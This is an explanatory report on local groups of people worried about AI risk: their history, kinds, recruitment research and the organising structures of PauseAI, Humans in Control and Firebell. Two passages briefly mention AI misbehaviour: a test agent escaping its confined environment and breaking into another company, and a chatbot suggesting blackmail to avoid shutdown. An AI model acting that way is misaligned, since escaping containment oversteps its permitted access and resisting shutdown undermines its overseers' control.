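# Communities of people worried about AI risk: how they form, support their members and sustain political action

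## Who gathers over AI risk, and in what kinds of groups

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. Since about 2009, people who take this possibility seriously have gathered in local groups that meet regularly in person in a town, city or university. Some groups read research papers together. Others train students for jobs in the field, help members cope with fear, teach the public or campaign for new laws. Researchers have hardly studied these groups, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from the groups themselves, their funders and journalists.

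Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, a magazine feature from October 2026, describes Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student at the University of Leicester who believes that AI could cause human extinction within two years. She has put her degree on hold to try to prevent it, and says she cries about it a few times a week. Most experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims that humanity as a whole is in imminent danger, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). Someone with Rehman's views therefore probably spends much of the day among people who disagree or have never considered the question.

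Another reason to look for company appears in *Knowing too much alone*, a 2026 post by a coach whose clients work in AI safety, the field of research and policy that aims to prevent such harm. Clients say that when they try to tell friends how the work feels, the conversation either becomes a twenty-minute explanation of the technology or jumps to reassurance that somebody must have the problem under control. The friends lack background more than they lack agreement. The coach admits to having a professional interest in the subject and to reasoning by analogy with climate anxiety, without data on people who worry about AI.

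### A short history

The oldest groups belong to the rationalist community, a network of people who try to reason better and who first found each other through the blogs Overcoming Bias and Less Wrong. *Meetups & Local Communities*, by mingyuan, Ravid and Multicore, dates the community's first chapter, in New York, to 2009. AI was one topic among many from the start. The invitation *NY-area OB/LW meetup Saturday 10/3 7 PM* (2009) went out because many readers were coming to the city for the Singularity Summit, a conference on the prospect of machines that surpass human intelligence. In 2010 the New York group put a temporary taboo on discussing advanced AI so that members could concentrate on practical problems in their own lives. People could come across the idea of AI risk among friends at these meetups, but few of the groups were strictly AI-risk groups. The format has since spread widely.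 Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (2026), a list from a blog popular with rationalists, covers planned meetups in more than 180 cities.

Effective altruism, a movement devoted to finding out how to do the most good, provided a second network. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours helped to found the movement in 2011. Its guide *Meet people* points readers to hundreds of effective altruism groups and "a growing number of AI safety groups". The two kinds of group overlap because many effective altruists concluded that AI was the most pressing problem and chose their careers accordingly.

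Groups devoted to AI safety alone came later, above all at universities. An early community list, *AISafety.community*, had only 12 entries for student groups. Growth since then has depended partly on money. The funder Open Philanthropy used to pay student organisers directly, but in July 2025 *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) announced that Open Philanthropy was handing this work to Kairos, an organisation that trains and funds newcomers to the field. Kairos (2026) reports that the number of organisers it supports has since risen from 15 a semester to more than 100, and that it has raised $50 million for two years of work across all its programmes. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, a Kairos-funded project that looks for students willing to found groups, counts AI safety groups at only 37 of the top 100 universities in the United States.

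Campaign groups formed more recently. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, beginning with a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI wants to halt development of the most advanced AI until its makers can prove it safe and keep it under democratic control. It is now an international federation of chapters (local or national groups that formally belong to a larger campaign organisation). PauseAI US shares its origin and name but is a separate organisation.

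A wider range of people became involved in 2025 and 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade persuading elite institutions to take extinction risk seriously. By April 2026 several organisations were also courting the general public, for instance with an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley for people who make online videos. At the same time, many people were organising against AI for reasons that have little to do with extinction. Huck places Rehman alongside artists, housing campaigners and schoolchildren, amid complaints about lost jobs, scraped artwork and data centres' electricity use. People with these complaints may sign the same declarations and attend the same demonstrations as those who fear extinction, without sharing that fear.

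Interest in the narrower field rose too. Applications to SPAR, a research training programme run by Kairos, rose from 2,400 to 6,000 within six months of 2026. Many applicants said they applied because of recent events, including a July incident in which an OpenAI test agent escaped its confined environment and broke into Hugging Face, an AI company. Kairos also says that a larger share of the applications now seem weak.

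### Kinds of groups, and how many there are

It helps to sort the groups by what they are for, although few keep to a single purpose.

Discussion groups require the least from newcomers. AI Safety Melbourne, for example, welcomes anyone interested, whatever their experience, to dinners, talks and discussions. It also runs hackathons and makes submissions to government, so a discussion group can do some political work on the side.

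Study and career groups are mostly student societies. MIT AI Alignment, for example, helps students do research relevant to reducing the risks of advanced AI. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative lists it among the groups that began by reading papers together and became some of the field's best sources of recruits. The initiative, itself a recruiter, estimates that the most talented students often go from vague interest to a full-time job in six to twelve months.

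Groups for emotional support are much rarer. They offer peer support, which is help that people facing the same difficulty give one another, with or without a trained facilitator. The Undenial Club, for example, advertised a monthly discussion on living with the prospect of extinction, and its founder asked participants to accept the warnings of the most alarming experts instead of debating them.

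The AI Safety Awareness Project, an American nonprofit, focuses on public education. Its guiding principle, as stated in the slides for its *Where is AI in 2026 and Where is it Going?* (2026), is that everyone should have a voice in the direction of AI because AI will affect everyone. The project holds workshops for people with no technical background, often in libraries. Seattle Public Library's *Understanding AI for Older Adults* (2025) announced one such series, and 127 people attended a 2026 session in Berkeley, according to the project's event page. Most people come to a workshop like this for one evening, and they become a local group only if some of them keep meeting.

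Campaign groups such as PauseAI want a political result. As a PauseAI volunteer, for example, Rehman has handed out leaflets, organised media campaigns, given public talks and helped to set up an emergency protest.

The fullest list of groups is *Communities*, the directory on the website AISafety.com. At its update of 30 March 2026, it had 150 entries labelled "Local", of which 10 were inactive, leaving 140. About half of the 150 are university groups. The figure gives a sense of scale but is not an exact count. The directory includes some entries that are not quite groups, such as shared offices in London and Berkeley and a house in Blackpool that gives free lodging to people working for a pause. It lists PauseAI as one entry, though it has chapters in about a dozen countries, and it omits most effective altruism and rationalist groups. The entries also don't show how many people attend.

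### Professionals, volunteers and the worried public

Writers on the subject often run together three populations that differ in size, in motive and in what they do.

Professionals are a small group who earn their living in AI safety as researchers, policy staff or managers of training programmes. Kairos could identify about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes. Professionals use local groups partly to meet colleagues and future employers, including the AI companies that campaigners protest against. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many in the movement risk being "too cozy with AI companies".

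Unpaid volunteers may run a student society, teach library workshops or, like Rehman, campaign. Some, but not all, hope for a job in the field.

The worried public is far larger, and most of it belongs to no group. It also has different worries. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that people rank extinction lowest among their concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. Videos can reach many of these people. ControlAI, a British campaign organisation, got just over 8,000 views for everything on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, and 1.6 million for a single paid collaboration with an established creator. But people can watch a video without committing to anything. Hank Green, whose science channel carried one of ControlAI's sponsored episodes, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it silly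 that AI would kill everyone.

People do move between these populations. Kairos has seen participants drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs to work on AI safety, and others canvass for election candidates who care about it. But we can learn little about one population from evidence about another. The coach's clients are professionals, and their loneliness may not resemble that of a retired person who has just watched a frightening video. A poll can show that millions of people are uneasy without showing how many would come to a meeting.

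### Acting once and acting for years

Collective political action is what people do together to influence public decisions, such as protests, lobbying, joint letters and election work. The political scientist Hahrie Han, who studied civic associations for her 2014 book *How Organizations Develop Activists*, distinguishes two ways to produce it.

Mobilising means getting many people to do one thing once, such as sign a petition. Commons Library's *How Organizations Develop Activists* explains that Han calls this "transactional" because it activates people who already want to act. In an interview with the College Board, Han describes it as drawing on people's outrage and trying to reach a very large number of people. Organising means building relationships and skills so that members take on responsibility and then recruit and train others. The Change Agency quotes Han calling this "the transformational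 work of building democratic citizens".

In Scholars Strategy Network's *Organizing for Leadership* (2021), Han gives the example of someone who offers to stuff envelopes for an hour a week. A group that only mobilises accepts the hour, while a group that organises also gives the newcomer activities meant to strengthen their motivation and gradually involve them more. Han found that the chapters with high engagement did both.

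Sustained engagement is taking part repeatedly over months or years. Retention is the share of people active at one date who are still active at a later one. If a chapter has 40 active members in January and 10 of them are still active in December, its retention over that period is 25%, even if 50 newcomers have made the chapter larger. An organiser has to keep track of names to measure retention, because it can't be calculated from attendance figures alone.

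### The selection effect

Suppose a survey found that members of AI-risk groups contact their political representatives far more often than other worried people do. The difference could arise entirely from who joins, rather than from any effect of membership. Social scientists call this a selection effect.

In a hypothetical city, 1,000 people worry about AI. Of these, 200 are strongly committed, and 60% of them will contact their representative this year whatever happens. The other 800 are less committed, and 5% of them will do the same. A local group opens and attracts half of the strongly committed people and 10% of the rest, but it doesn't change anyone's behaviour.

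| | Committed people | Less committed people | Total | Share who act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 100, of whom 60 act | 80, of whom 4 act | 180, of whom 64 act | 36% |
| Non-members | 100, of whom 60 act | 720, of whom 36 act | 820, of whom 96 act | 12% |

Members of a group could be three times as likely to act as non-members even if the group had no effect, because committed people are more likely both to join and to act. Comparing members with equally committed non-members would show this, since both would act at the same rate. But commitment is hard to observe, and a survey that covers only membership and action will not measure it.

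Departures can make matters worse. If 60 of the 80 less committed members leave by the summer, 120 members remain, of whom 61 will act. The members' rate rises from 36% to 51% only because the less active ones left, but it looks as if staying in the group makes people more active.

Political scientists know this problem from research on voluntary associations of every kind. They ask whether an association works as a school, which teaches its members to be active citizens, or as a pool, which collects people who were active already. An early paper titled *Schools or pools of democracy?* names education and personality as traits that could produce the whole correlation between membership and political activity. The full study, *Schools or pools of democracy?* (2016), used panel data (repeated surveys of the same people) to follow individuals as they joined and left associations. That design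 is much stronger than a single survey because researchers can compare each person's behaviour before and after joining. An experiment that offered places in a group by lottery would be stronger still.

Most of the evidence on AI-risk groups is fairly weak. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative cites a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which involvement in a university group was the most common career influence. The survey covered only people who had ended up in the field, so it missed students who attended the same groups and went on to do something else. Kairos acknowledges that some of the people in its 80 placements might have found such work anyway. It believes a large fraction of the placements are due mainly to its efforts, partly because many of these people had dealt with no other programme and partly because of surveys taken before and after. But students whose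 interest is already rising are likely to apply, and they would probably report more commitment a few months later even without the programme.

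## How worried people find and join a group

Far more people worry about AI than belong to a group that does anything about it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of American adults are concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The 38% who are very concerned amount to roughly 100 million people. PauseAI said in mid-2026 that about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer across its international federation. It also said that the largest AI safety protest up to then, a march in London that February, had drawn about 300 people. These figures come from different countries and count different things, and pollsters don't seem to have asked the public about membership of AI-risk groups, but the gap is too wide for any plausible correction to close.

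### How much people worry, and how much it matters to them

Other polls from the autumn of 2026 found widespread unease. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 American adults surveyed in late September thought AI was developing too quickly, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, by 76% to 54%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows a similar split, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

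Much of this worry is about people misusing AI rather than machines escaping human control. When Quinnipiac asked which was the greater concern, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The Seismic Foundation, which surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries, found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. That is hard to reconcile with Quinnipiac's 73%, though the countries, dates and questions all differ. Mentioning human survival in a question probably makes people more likely to say they are worried, and almost half of the 73% were only "somewhat" concerned.

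People also rank AI well below other issues. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports an October AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults, who could name several issues as among the most important to their vote. In it, 85% named the economy, 69% health care, 64% the war with Iran and 35% AI. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which the economy, health care and Iran also led voters' priorities. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026), Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours writes that large majorities already want AI developed more carefully, but the issue "isn't yet extremely important to them".

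Low priority can explain only part of the gap between worrying about AI risk and joining a group, because most people who put the economy first don't join a group about the economy either. Joining also takes a free evening, some courage and usually an invitation.

### Which messages lead people to act

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, calls the problem a "mobilization gap" in a funding proposal on the grants website Manifund. It asked for $52,750 to test messages about AI on the public, study earlier movements against technologies such as nuclear power, and interview 20 to 30 movement leaders. It promised to measure actions, such as signing a petition, as well as stated intentions.

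In March 2026 Social Change Lab reported a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, which appears to be the result of this project. It measured how willing participants were to act after reading about different harms from AI. Environmental harm scored highest on the resulting index, at 100 points, while job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

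People were randomly assigned what to read, so the selection effect can't explain the ranking. This makes the trial better evidence than most of what exists on AI-risk groups. Still, signing a petition is a single act, and the researchers did not track whether anyone later attended a meeting. An average across the public is also weak evidence about the unusual people who start or sustain a chapter. If one reader in a thousand joined a local group because of a warning about extinction, this would barely show in a trial of this size, but a campaign that reached a million people would gain a thousand members.

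Trippenbach and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, also favour messages about nearer harms. They argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that people respond more to threats to their jobs, relationships and mental health. But campaigners may be able to warn about both. In experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms.

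PauseAI has tried to combine concerns about present-day harms and catastrophe. Its campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" uses concern about employment to start conversations about catastrophe. PauseAI also says that people who came to the London march because of present-day harms supported a pause at the closing assembly. This is an organiser's account of one afternoon, and it does not include how many of those people came back.

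### From first exposure to first task

A person who ends up active in a group has usually gone through five stages: hearing about the risk, worrying about it privately, meeting someone already involved, going to a first meeting and taking on a first task. The order can vary, and nobody has published figures for how many people AI-risk groups lose at each stage. PauseAI could not track participation until 2026, when it introduced a tool for emailing politicians. The rest of this section therefore relies on organisers' impressions and some inference.

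**First exposure.** Many people now hear about AI risk from a video or a news story. *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) describes how the resignation of an AI researcher, Jacob Coxon, brought talk of mass extinction to a huge audience that September. Other researchers had quit with similar warnings, but hardly anyone outside the field had noticed. Lambert attributes the difference to the year's events, including the break-in at Hugging Face, which had already made outsiders wonder whether they should care.

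Makers of videos compete for views. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI safety, posted a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", after which it reached 10 million views. Nearly all of those viewers will have done nothing further, so more people surely drop out at this stage than at any other.

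**Private worry.** Some viewers stay worried and tell nobody. Wiblin puts telling friends, family and colleagues first among his suggestions because so many people skip it. Even some volunteers at PauseAI's first training conference, in 2025, felt awkward talking to their families about AI risk. Worried people may keep quiet partly because they think their view is rarer than it is. In fact, 64% of Americans say AI is moving too fast, so a person who raises the subject at dinner will probably find some agreement on at least that point.

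**Contact with a member.** A directory of local groups has only about 140 active entries worldwide, so most people have no group nearby, and their first contact is often with a stranger on a chat server or a video call. The organisation may then be slow to answer. PauseAI says newcomers are arriving faster than the federation as a whole can take them in, although some chapters have room. If so, it is losing people who have already decided to help, and a better video would only add to the number waiting.

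At a first meeting, newcomers may not understand the jargon everyone else uses. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the research nonprofit Palisade Research, warned an audience of video makers about this problem, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. He said that terms such as "mesa-optimizers" mean nothing to outsiders and that "No one will understand you." He was talking about videos, but the warning applies at least as well to study groups that have met for years.

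**First task.** Somebody who enjoyed the meeting may still go home with nothing to do. PauseAI tries to give volunteers clearly bounded work, and it says that people recruited by other organisers tend to stay when they have some ownership of what they do. The task can also be too small to lead anywhere. Sending a ready-made email takes less than a minute, and the sender need not meet anyone. (How a group keeps its volunteers is a matter for later sections.)

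### The founder of PauseAI Phoenix

The founder of PauseAI Phoenix, a volunteer with both PauseAI and PauseAI US, has published an account of going through these stages in an unusual order. From March 2023 the founder grew steadily more anxious about extinction. Over about a year, this led them to donate to AI-risk organisations, help with projects to bring people into AI safety, and volunteer actively for PauseAI online. They could do all of this from home, and they knew they were holding back.

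The founder of a local group in Arizona broke down crying in the shower one evening and resolved to do whatever seemed most useful, however unpleasant. That turned out to be starting the group, at a time when Arizona had no other organiser. The founder began by handing out flyers, because even someone with social anxiety would find that hard to get wrong. The founder expected mockery and was terrified, but almost everyone was nice and the afternoon was fun.

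The group now holds regular events. The founder has spoken to state and federal politicians, and reports that one state representative drafted an AI transparency bill after a single meeting. The account includes no outside evidence of how much the meeting contributed to the bill.

The founder knew no members nearby, but had spent a year among other volunteers online before handing out a single flyer. The founder's concern was strong from early on, but the willingness to do something frightening in public came much later, when flyering made that step small enough to take.

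We can't tell from one success how common this route is. Others may have felt the same fear, handed out the same flyers and given up after a month, but people rarely publish accounts of giving up. PauseAI says local groups sometimes ended because one or two main volunteers became busy or moved away.

### Who brings people in

Sociologists' best-known findings about recruitment to other movements concern the role of friends. Snow, Zurcher and Ekland-Olson (1980), in *Social Networks and Social Movements*, combined their own research with earlier studies of how religious and political movements in the United States recruited members. In every movement but one, most members had joined through someone they already knew, typically between 60% and 90% of them. The figure was about four in five in Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement that Snow had studied closely.

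The exception was Hare Krishna, which recruited mainly among strangers in public places. The paper attributes this to Hare Krishna's expectation that members leave their former lives behind, which left them few outside friends to invite. An AI-risk group whose members see only each other would have the same problem.

These figures cover only people who joined, so they don't show how likely someone with a friend in the movement is to join. Even if 80% of members came through a friend, most friends of members may have said no, and a study of members would leave them out.

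*Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (McAdam, 1986) uses original application forms to compare 720 people who took part in Freedom Summer with 239 who were accepted but withdrew before it started. In this 1964 project, civil rights organisations recruited volunteers, mostly white students from northern universities, to spend the summer in Mississippi registering Black voters and teaching. The work was dangerous, and members of the Ku Klux Klan murdered three project workers in the first days. About a quarter of the accepted applicants in the study withdrew, even though they had filled in a long form to get a place.

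The forms asked applicants why they wanted to go, and both those who went and those who stayed at home expressed strong support for the cause. The forms also asked for the names of people to keep informed over the summer, which let McAdam see who knew whom. The two groups differed little in strength of conviction, but those who went belonged to more organisations, had more experience of civil rights work and had closer ties to others who were going.

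The comparison is much better than a study of members alone because everyone in it had wanted to go, but it doesn't remove the selection effect entirely. Two friends who both went to Mississippi may have influenced each other, or they may have become friends because both were the kind of person who would go.

Whether a friend's company encourages someone to join also depends on what it means to them. McAdam and Paulsen (1993), in *Specifying the Relationship Between Social Ties and Activism*, studied the same applicants again, adding questionnaires completed some twenty years later by 212 participants and 118 people who had withdrawn. They concluded that a tie encouraged someone to go only when it supported an identity the person already cared about and connected that identity to the project. A devout applicant, for instance, might have had friends at church who saw going to Mississippi as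 a Christian duty. Applicants also needed someone to ask them directly, and no strong opposition from others who mattered to them, such as parents. The findings call for caution because people were describing their 1964 relationships from memory.

This suggests that a friend's general appeal to join an AI-risk group may be less effective than one from the right friend. A teacher might join because other teachers treat the issue as part of looking after children. A software engineer who has a friend in PauseAI may still stay away if everyone at work admires the AI companies. Nobody has tested this on AI-risk groups, but an organiser could easily do so by asking every newcomer who invited them and which people in their life disapprove.

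### Why one contact may not be enough

The sociologist Damon Centola's *How Behavior Spreads* (2018) offers a reason why clusters of friends matter so much. It distinguishes simple contagion, which takes only one contact, from complex contagion, in which people need to see several others act first. News usually spreads by simple contagion. Joining a protest is more likely to spread by complex contagion, because it takes time and could be embarrassing, and seeing a second friend join makes it seem safer and more reasonable.

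Suppose people go to a meeting only after two people they trust have gone. Ana and Ben go to the first meeting. Carla trusts both of them, so she goes to the second. Dev trusts Ben and Carla and goes to the third, and Eli trusts Carla and Dev and goes to the fourth. The group has grown from two people to five, and it can keep growing as long as someone outside it trusts two people who have gone.

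Now suppose Ana and Ben live in different cities and have no friends in common. Each tells all ten of their friends about the meeting. Twenty people have heard of it, more than in the first case, but each knows only one person who went, so nobody else comes.

Centola tested the idea in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010). He placed 1,528 people in online networks and gave each of them a few anonymous "health buddies". Participants got an email whenever a buddy signed up to a health forum. Some networks consisted of overlapping clusters and others of random links. About 54% of people signed up in the clustered networks, compared with 38% in the random ones. Centola assigned people to the networks at random, so differences in personality can't explain the result.

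This is a reason for a campaign with few supporters to concentrate on one university department or congregation instead of seeking a single enthusiast in each of fifty towns. It also helps explain why people like the founder of PauseAI Phoenix are so rare. Someone who acts with no local example has a very low threshold, and a movement that depends on such people will grow slowly.

### Online recruits and Firebell

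The classic studies describe movements that recruited face to face, whereas PauseAI found its first members on a chat server. The participants in Centola's experiment were strangers who never met, yet they were more likely to sign up to a health forum after several signals from their online buddies than after one. So online contacts can reinforce each other. But signing up to a forum is easy, and the result may not extend to anything that requires courage. The Mississippi findings have the opposite limitation, because they come from volunteers who faced the Klan. Most of what AI-risk groups ask of newcomers, such as handing out flyers, is harder than joining a forum but much less dangerous than what those volunteers did.

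Online methods reach people that friends do not, and reach them faster. LSE describes a randomised field trial with the climate movement Extinction Rebellion that reached more than 350,000 Facebook users, to find out which words and images made people willing to get involved locally. Getting people to do more than join is harder. *The Structure of Online Activism* (Lewis, Gray and Meierhenrich, 2014) examined complete records for 1.2 million members of a Facebook campaign about the mass killings in Darfur. Most members did nothing more than click to join. More than 99% never gave money through the campaign, and nearly three-quarters recruited nobody.

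Firebell is a membership group proposed in November 2026 by Katja Grace, a researcher known for surveys of AI experts. *Memo* (Grace, 2026) proposes that people join by endorsing a short statement, still to be written, that would call AI a grave danger to humanity and treat the situation as an emergency. Members would then "make noise" by spreading the word and recruiting others. Suggestions range from hosting dinners and writing to friends to ringing a bell across a city at 8pm every night. Members could talk in a private forum, and leaderboards might track who had recruited the most people. Grace was still asking readers whether they would join.

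A dispute about whether to involve the public at all underlies the proposal. Some people around Grace treat public opinion as hard to control and capable of great damage once roused. In Grace (2026), *Live disagreements with people around me*, she replies that involving the public is not very dangerous, and that regulating AI too little would be vastly worse than regulating it too much.

Firebell's approach to recruitment fits the research better than its easy entry suggests. Talking to relatives at Thanksgiving uses the personal ties that Snow and colleagues found so productive. If neighbours knew what the bell meant, hearing it from several houses on their street would give them more than one example to follow. Grace also gives a good practical reason for having a single statement, which is that people can more easily notice when the message drifts.

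The weak point comes after someone endorses the statement. A worried person could endorse it without speaking to another member, and so skip the stages at which somebody learns their name and gives them something to do. Leaderboards could make this worse by rewarding members for collecting signatures from people who never act. Firebell could find out early whether it has this problem by counting how many new members take a second action within a month, and comparing those who joined through a friend with those who came through a link.

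## How a local group is started and kept running

People who are worried about AI risk and want to do more than endorse a statement usually need others to work with, but most towns have no group to join. Starting a group is fairly easy. Keeping it going for years is harder, and the organisations behind AI-risk groups have tried several ways of structuring them. Most accounts of these structures come from the people who run them, and no outsider seems to have checked whether some help groups last longer than others.

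### Founding a group in Germany

*Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* (Da Rui and Fournes, 2026) describes how PauseAI's German chapter starts local groups. The paper was written to raise money. Maxime Fournes is PauseAI's chief executive, and a co-lead of the German chapter contributed to the text.

A local group starts with a leader, who may be an existing volunteer who begins organising or someone the chapter finds by contacting effective altruism and AI safety groups. A volunteer who manages local groups full-time then plans a first event with the people in that city, travels there, and helps them hand out flyers and advertise online.

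After the event, the new group joins a monthly call with the other local groups, and the chapter adds it to a "KPI matrix", a table of performance indicators. The chapter offers meeting topics and activities to groups that want help. Local volunteers often try their own ideas instead, and the chapter can repeat the successful ones elsewhere. If a group's leader has to leave, the chapter takes responsibility for keeping the group stable.

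The visit probably matters a great deal, because it gives a new leader in Germany help from someone who has started a group before. The founder of PauseAI Phoenix had to hand out the first flyers without a local colleague. On the monthly call, the leader can ask other organisers for advice. If attendance falls from twelve people to five over three months, the chapter has a chance to notice before the group disappears.

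Da Rui and Fournes don't explain how the chapter keeps a group stable after its leader leaves, although this is surely the hardest step. They also don't say how many groups were founded this way or what share survived. The chapter wants its local groups to depend less on single individuals, but the procedure relies heavily on one full-time volunteer, so that dependence may have just shifted from the local groups to the chapter.

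PauseAI publishes a guide for organisers of local groups. It recommends starting with a chat group and a partner, because organising is easier and more fun with two people. It then recommends writing a campaign plan, preferably with numerical targets, such as 10 volunteers, 50 letters to congressional offices and 3 articles in local newspapers. It also advises organisers to decide how many hours a week they want to give. PauseAI US, which recruits volunteers to lead its own local groups, asks them for 5 to 10 hours a week.

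The guide recommends that the organiser meet each new volunteer one-to-one to find out why they came, suggest a role that suits them, and agree on a next step. One volunteer might write to newspapers while another contacts trade unions and climate groups. Team meetings should last about an hour and take place between once a week and once a month. At each meeting, everyone reports what they have done since the last one and names a task they will do before the next. PauseAI also recommends drinks, shared meals and game nights, on the theory that volunteers who like each other work better together.

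This is sensible advice, though a guide isn't evidence of how many groups follow it. A co-founder of PauseAI Australia has described trying to lobby without such support. The co-founder spent about six hours drafting a first email to a politician, and left a meeting "confused and demoralised" after a staffer said that AI policy wasn't their department. The chapter now shares sample emails and offers newcomers an experienced companion for their first meeting.

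### PauseAI's federation

After PauseAI outgrew its founder's chat server, it had a leadership team of around twenty people, but a different mix of them came to each meeting. Since a change of leadership in December 2025, a small paid executive team has run the organisation, and senior volunteers and chapter leads advise it through a council.

PauseAI Global (2026), the federation's central organisation, issued a charter in March that sorts groups into tiers by maturity, accountability and the support they receive. A Local Group is an informal gathering of people in a city or country. It needs approval from the head of its country's chapter or from PauseAI's organising director before it can use the federation's resources or appear on the website. A Chapter is a formally recognised group that has shown it can run sustained campaigns and keep a core team together. Chapters get more help from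 PauseAI Global and carry more responsibility for the movement's reputation.

PauseAI chapters decide almost everything for themselves, but they must adopt PauseAI's values, mission statement, public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct. They may add to these but not contradict them. Every member signs the code of conduct, which is meant partly to protect the movement against violence. Local groups pass requests from regional media to their national chapter, and important press requests go to PauseAI's communications director.

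PauseAI enforces these rules mainly by controlling who can use its name. Chapters use it under a brand licence that the central organisation can revoke. In mid-2026 PauseAI was also bringing chapters' web domains and social media accounts under central control so that it could withdraw them too. A chapter that broke the rules could therefore lose its name, website and online followers, but its members could carry on under another name.

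A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances. A new chapter with ten such members out of twenty could easily turn into a campaign against a local data centre. The Australian chapter lets people raise other concerns but tries to bring the conversation back to extinction.

However, central control may leave members feeling little of the ownership that PauseAI relies on to keep them, because they can't change what their group says in public. PauseAI tries to make up for this by letting chapters choose their own activities.

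Chapters also learn from each other. An Australian volunteer proposed ethical investment guidelines that would consider how much companies contribute to catastrophic risk. When the director took the idea to a meeting of national chapters, a representative from another country who had worked on climate campaigns warned within minutes that companies could use such guidelines to look responsible, and gave examples of greenwashing. An isolated group might have taken months to learn this.

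PauseAI has developed its rules on messaging further than its ways of measuring results. The German chapter tracks its local groups. But in mid-2026 the central organisation was still setting up a database of contacts and responses, and the Australians were still working out how to tell which of their activities were effective. Without such records, it would be hard to check whether a chapter had met a target.

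### The complaint about PauseAI US

Da Rui and Fournes's appeal mentions PauseAI US only to say that it is a separate organisation with different leaders and a different approach. A commenter, Dave Kasten, objected that nobody could evaluate PauseAI without understanding what PauseAI US does. He argued that any complete or candid history of PauseAI had to cover how the two had developed together, and recommended that an organisation seeking donations be more open.

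A PauseAI staff member replied that the post was already very long, that the relationship was not central to it, and that mentioning another organisation would confuse readers, who already mix up the two. The staff member promised a fuller answer, and later said that Fournes would give it after his leave because he knew the history better. A late August 2026 copy of the discussion on PauseAI's appeal does not contain that answer.

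Kasten has a personal stake. He says Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, has repeatedly made unfair personal attacks on him and others on Twitter, and that both organisations refused to speak out against the attacks. Alvaro Cuba, one of three employees of PauseAI US, defended Elmore for confronting people who join AI companies, because he too considers such work morally wrong. He said the organisation's top priority was getting volunteers to meet congressional offices.

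The complaint seems fair whatever one thinks of that quarrel. The two organisations share an origin and most of a name, so the conduct of one affects the reputation of the other, and a donor would reasonably want to know how they separated. PauseAI's brand licence doesn't solve this problem, because it binds chapters and PauseAI US isn't one. Still, the omission doesn't make the description of PauseAI's own groups false.

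Another commenter disputed PauseAI's claim that people worried about present-day harms came to support a pause after the London march. The commenter, who was at the closing assembly, did not think anyone there had changed their mind. Tables of about eight people discussed their worries, and one person from each table read out a list. Before the march began, the organisers had already agreed to call for a pause. This is one attendee's memory, but it is a reason to treat PauseAI's descriptions of its own successes with caution.

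### Humans in Control and Torchbearer Community

Humans in Control is an American organisation that wants AI safeguards to matter in the 2028 presidential election. Vael Gates founded it in January 2026. In August Gates handed over to Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate organisation 350.org, because Warnow had much more experience running grassroots campaigns. Founders often find it hard to leave, so an early and friendly handover is a promising sign.

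The organisation uses what it calls a "snowflake" model, in which paid staff recruit and train volunteer leaders, who then recruit and lead teams of their own. It asks volunteers to give time regularly and wants them to take charge of a team or project. It especially wants students, parents and people in small cities or rural areas, and it concentrates on states likely to vote early in the primaries, where candidates are still forming their positions. Volunteers also found chapters and give public presentations, and those who live far from a chapter can work remotely.

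PauseAI's similar idea, recursive organising, is that a chapter lead should teach other people to do the work and help the best of them become leaders. Either method produces growth only if enough volunteers go on to lead. Suppose every leader recruits a team of five. If two of the five later start their own teams, each round produces twice as many new teams as the last. If only one volunteer in ten does so, each round produces half as many, and growth stops unless staff keep recruiting new leaders.

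Da Rui and Fournes give no figure for this share. Humans in Control says that people have been willing to take part, but that it is too early to tell whether they will stay, accept real responsibility and build teams that can continue without close direction from staff. Its announcement, which also asks for donations, is unusually frank about how the organisation might fail. For example, chapters may grow too slowly to matter by 2028, or people may care about the present harms of AI without wanting to organise against loss of control.

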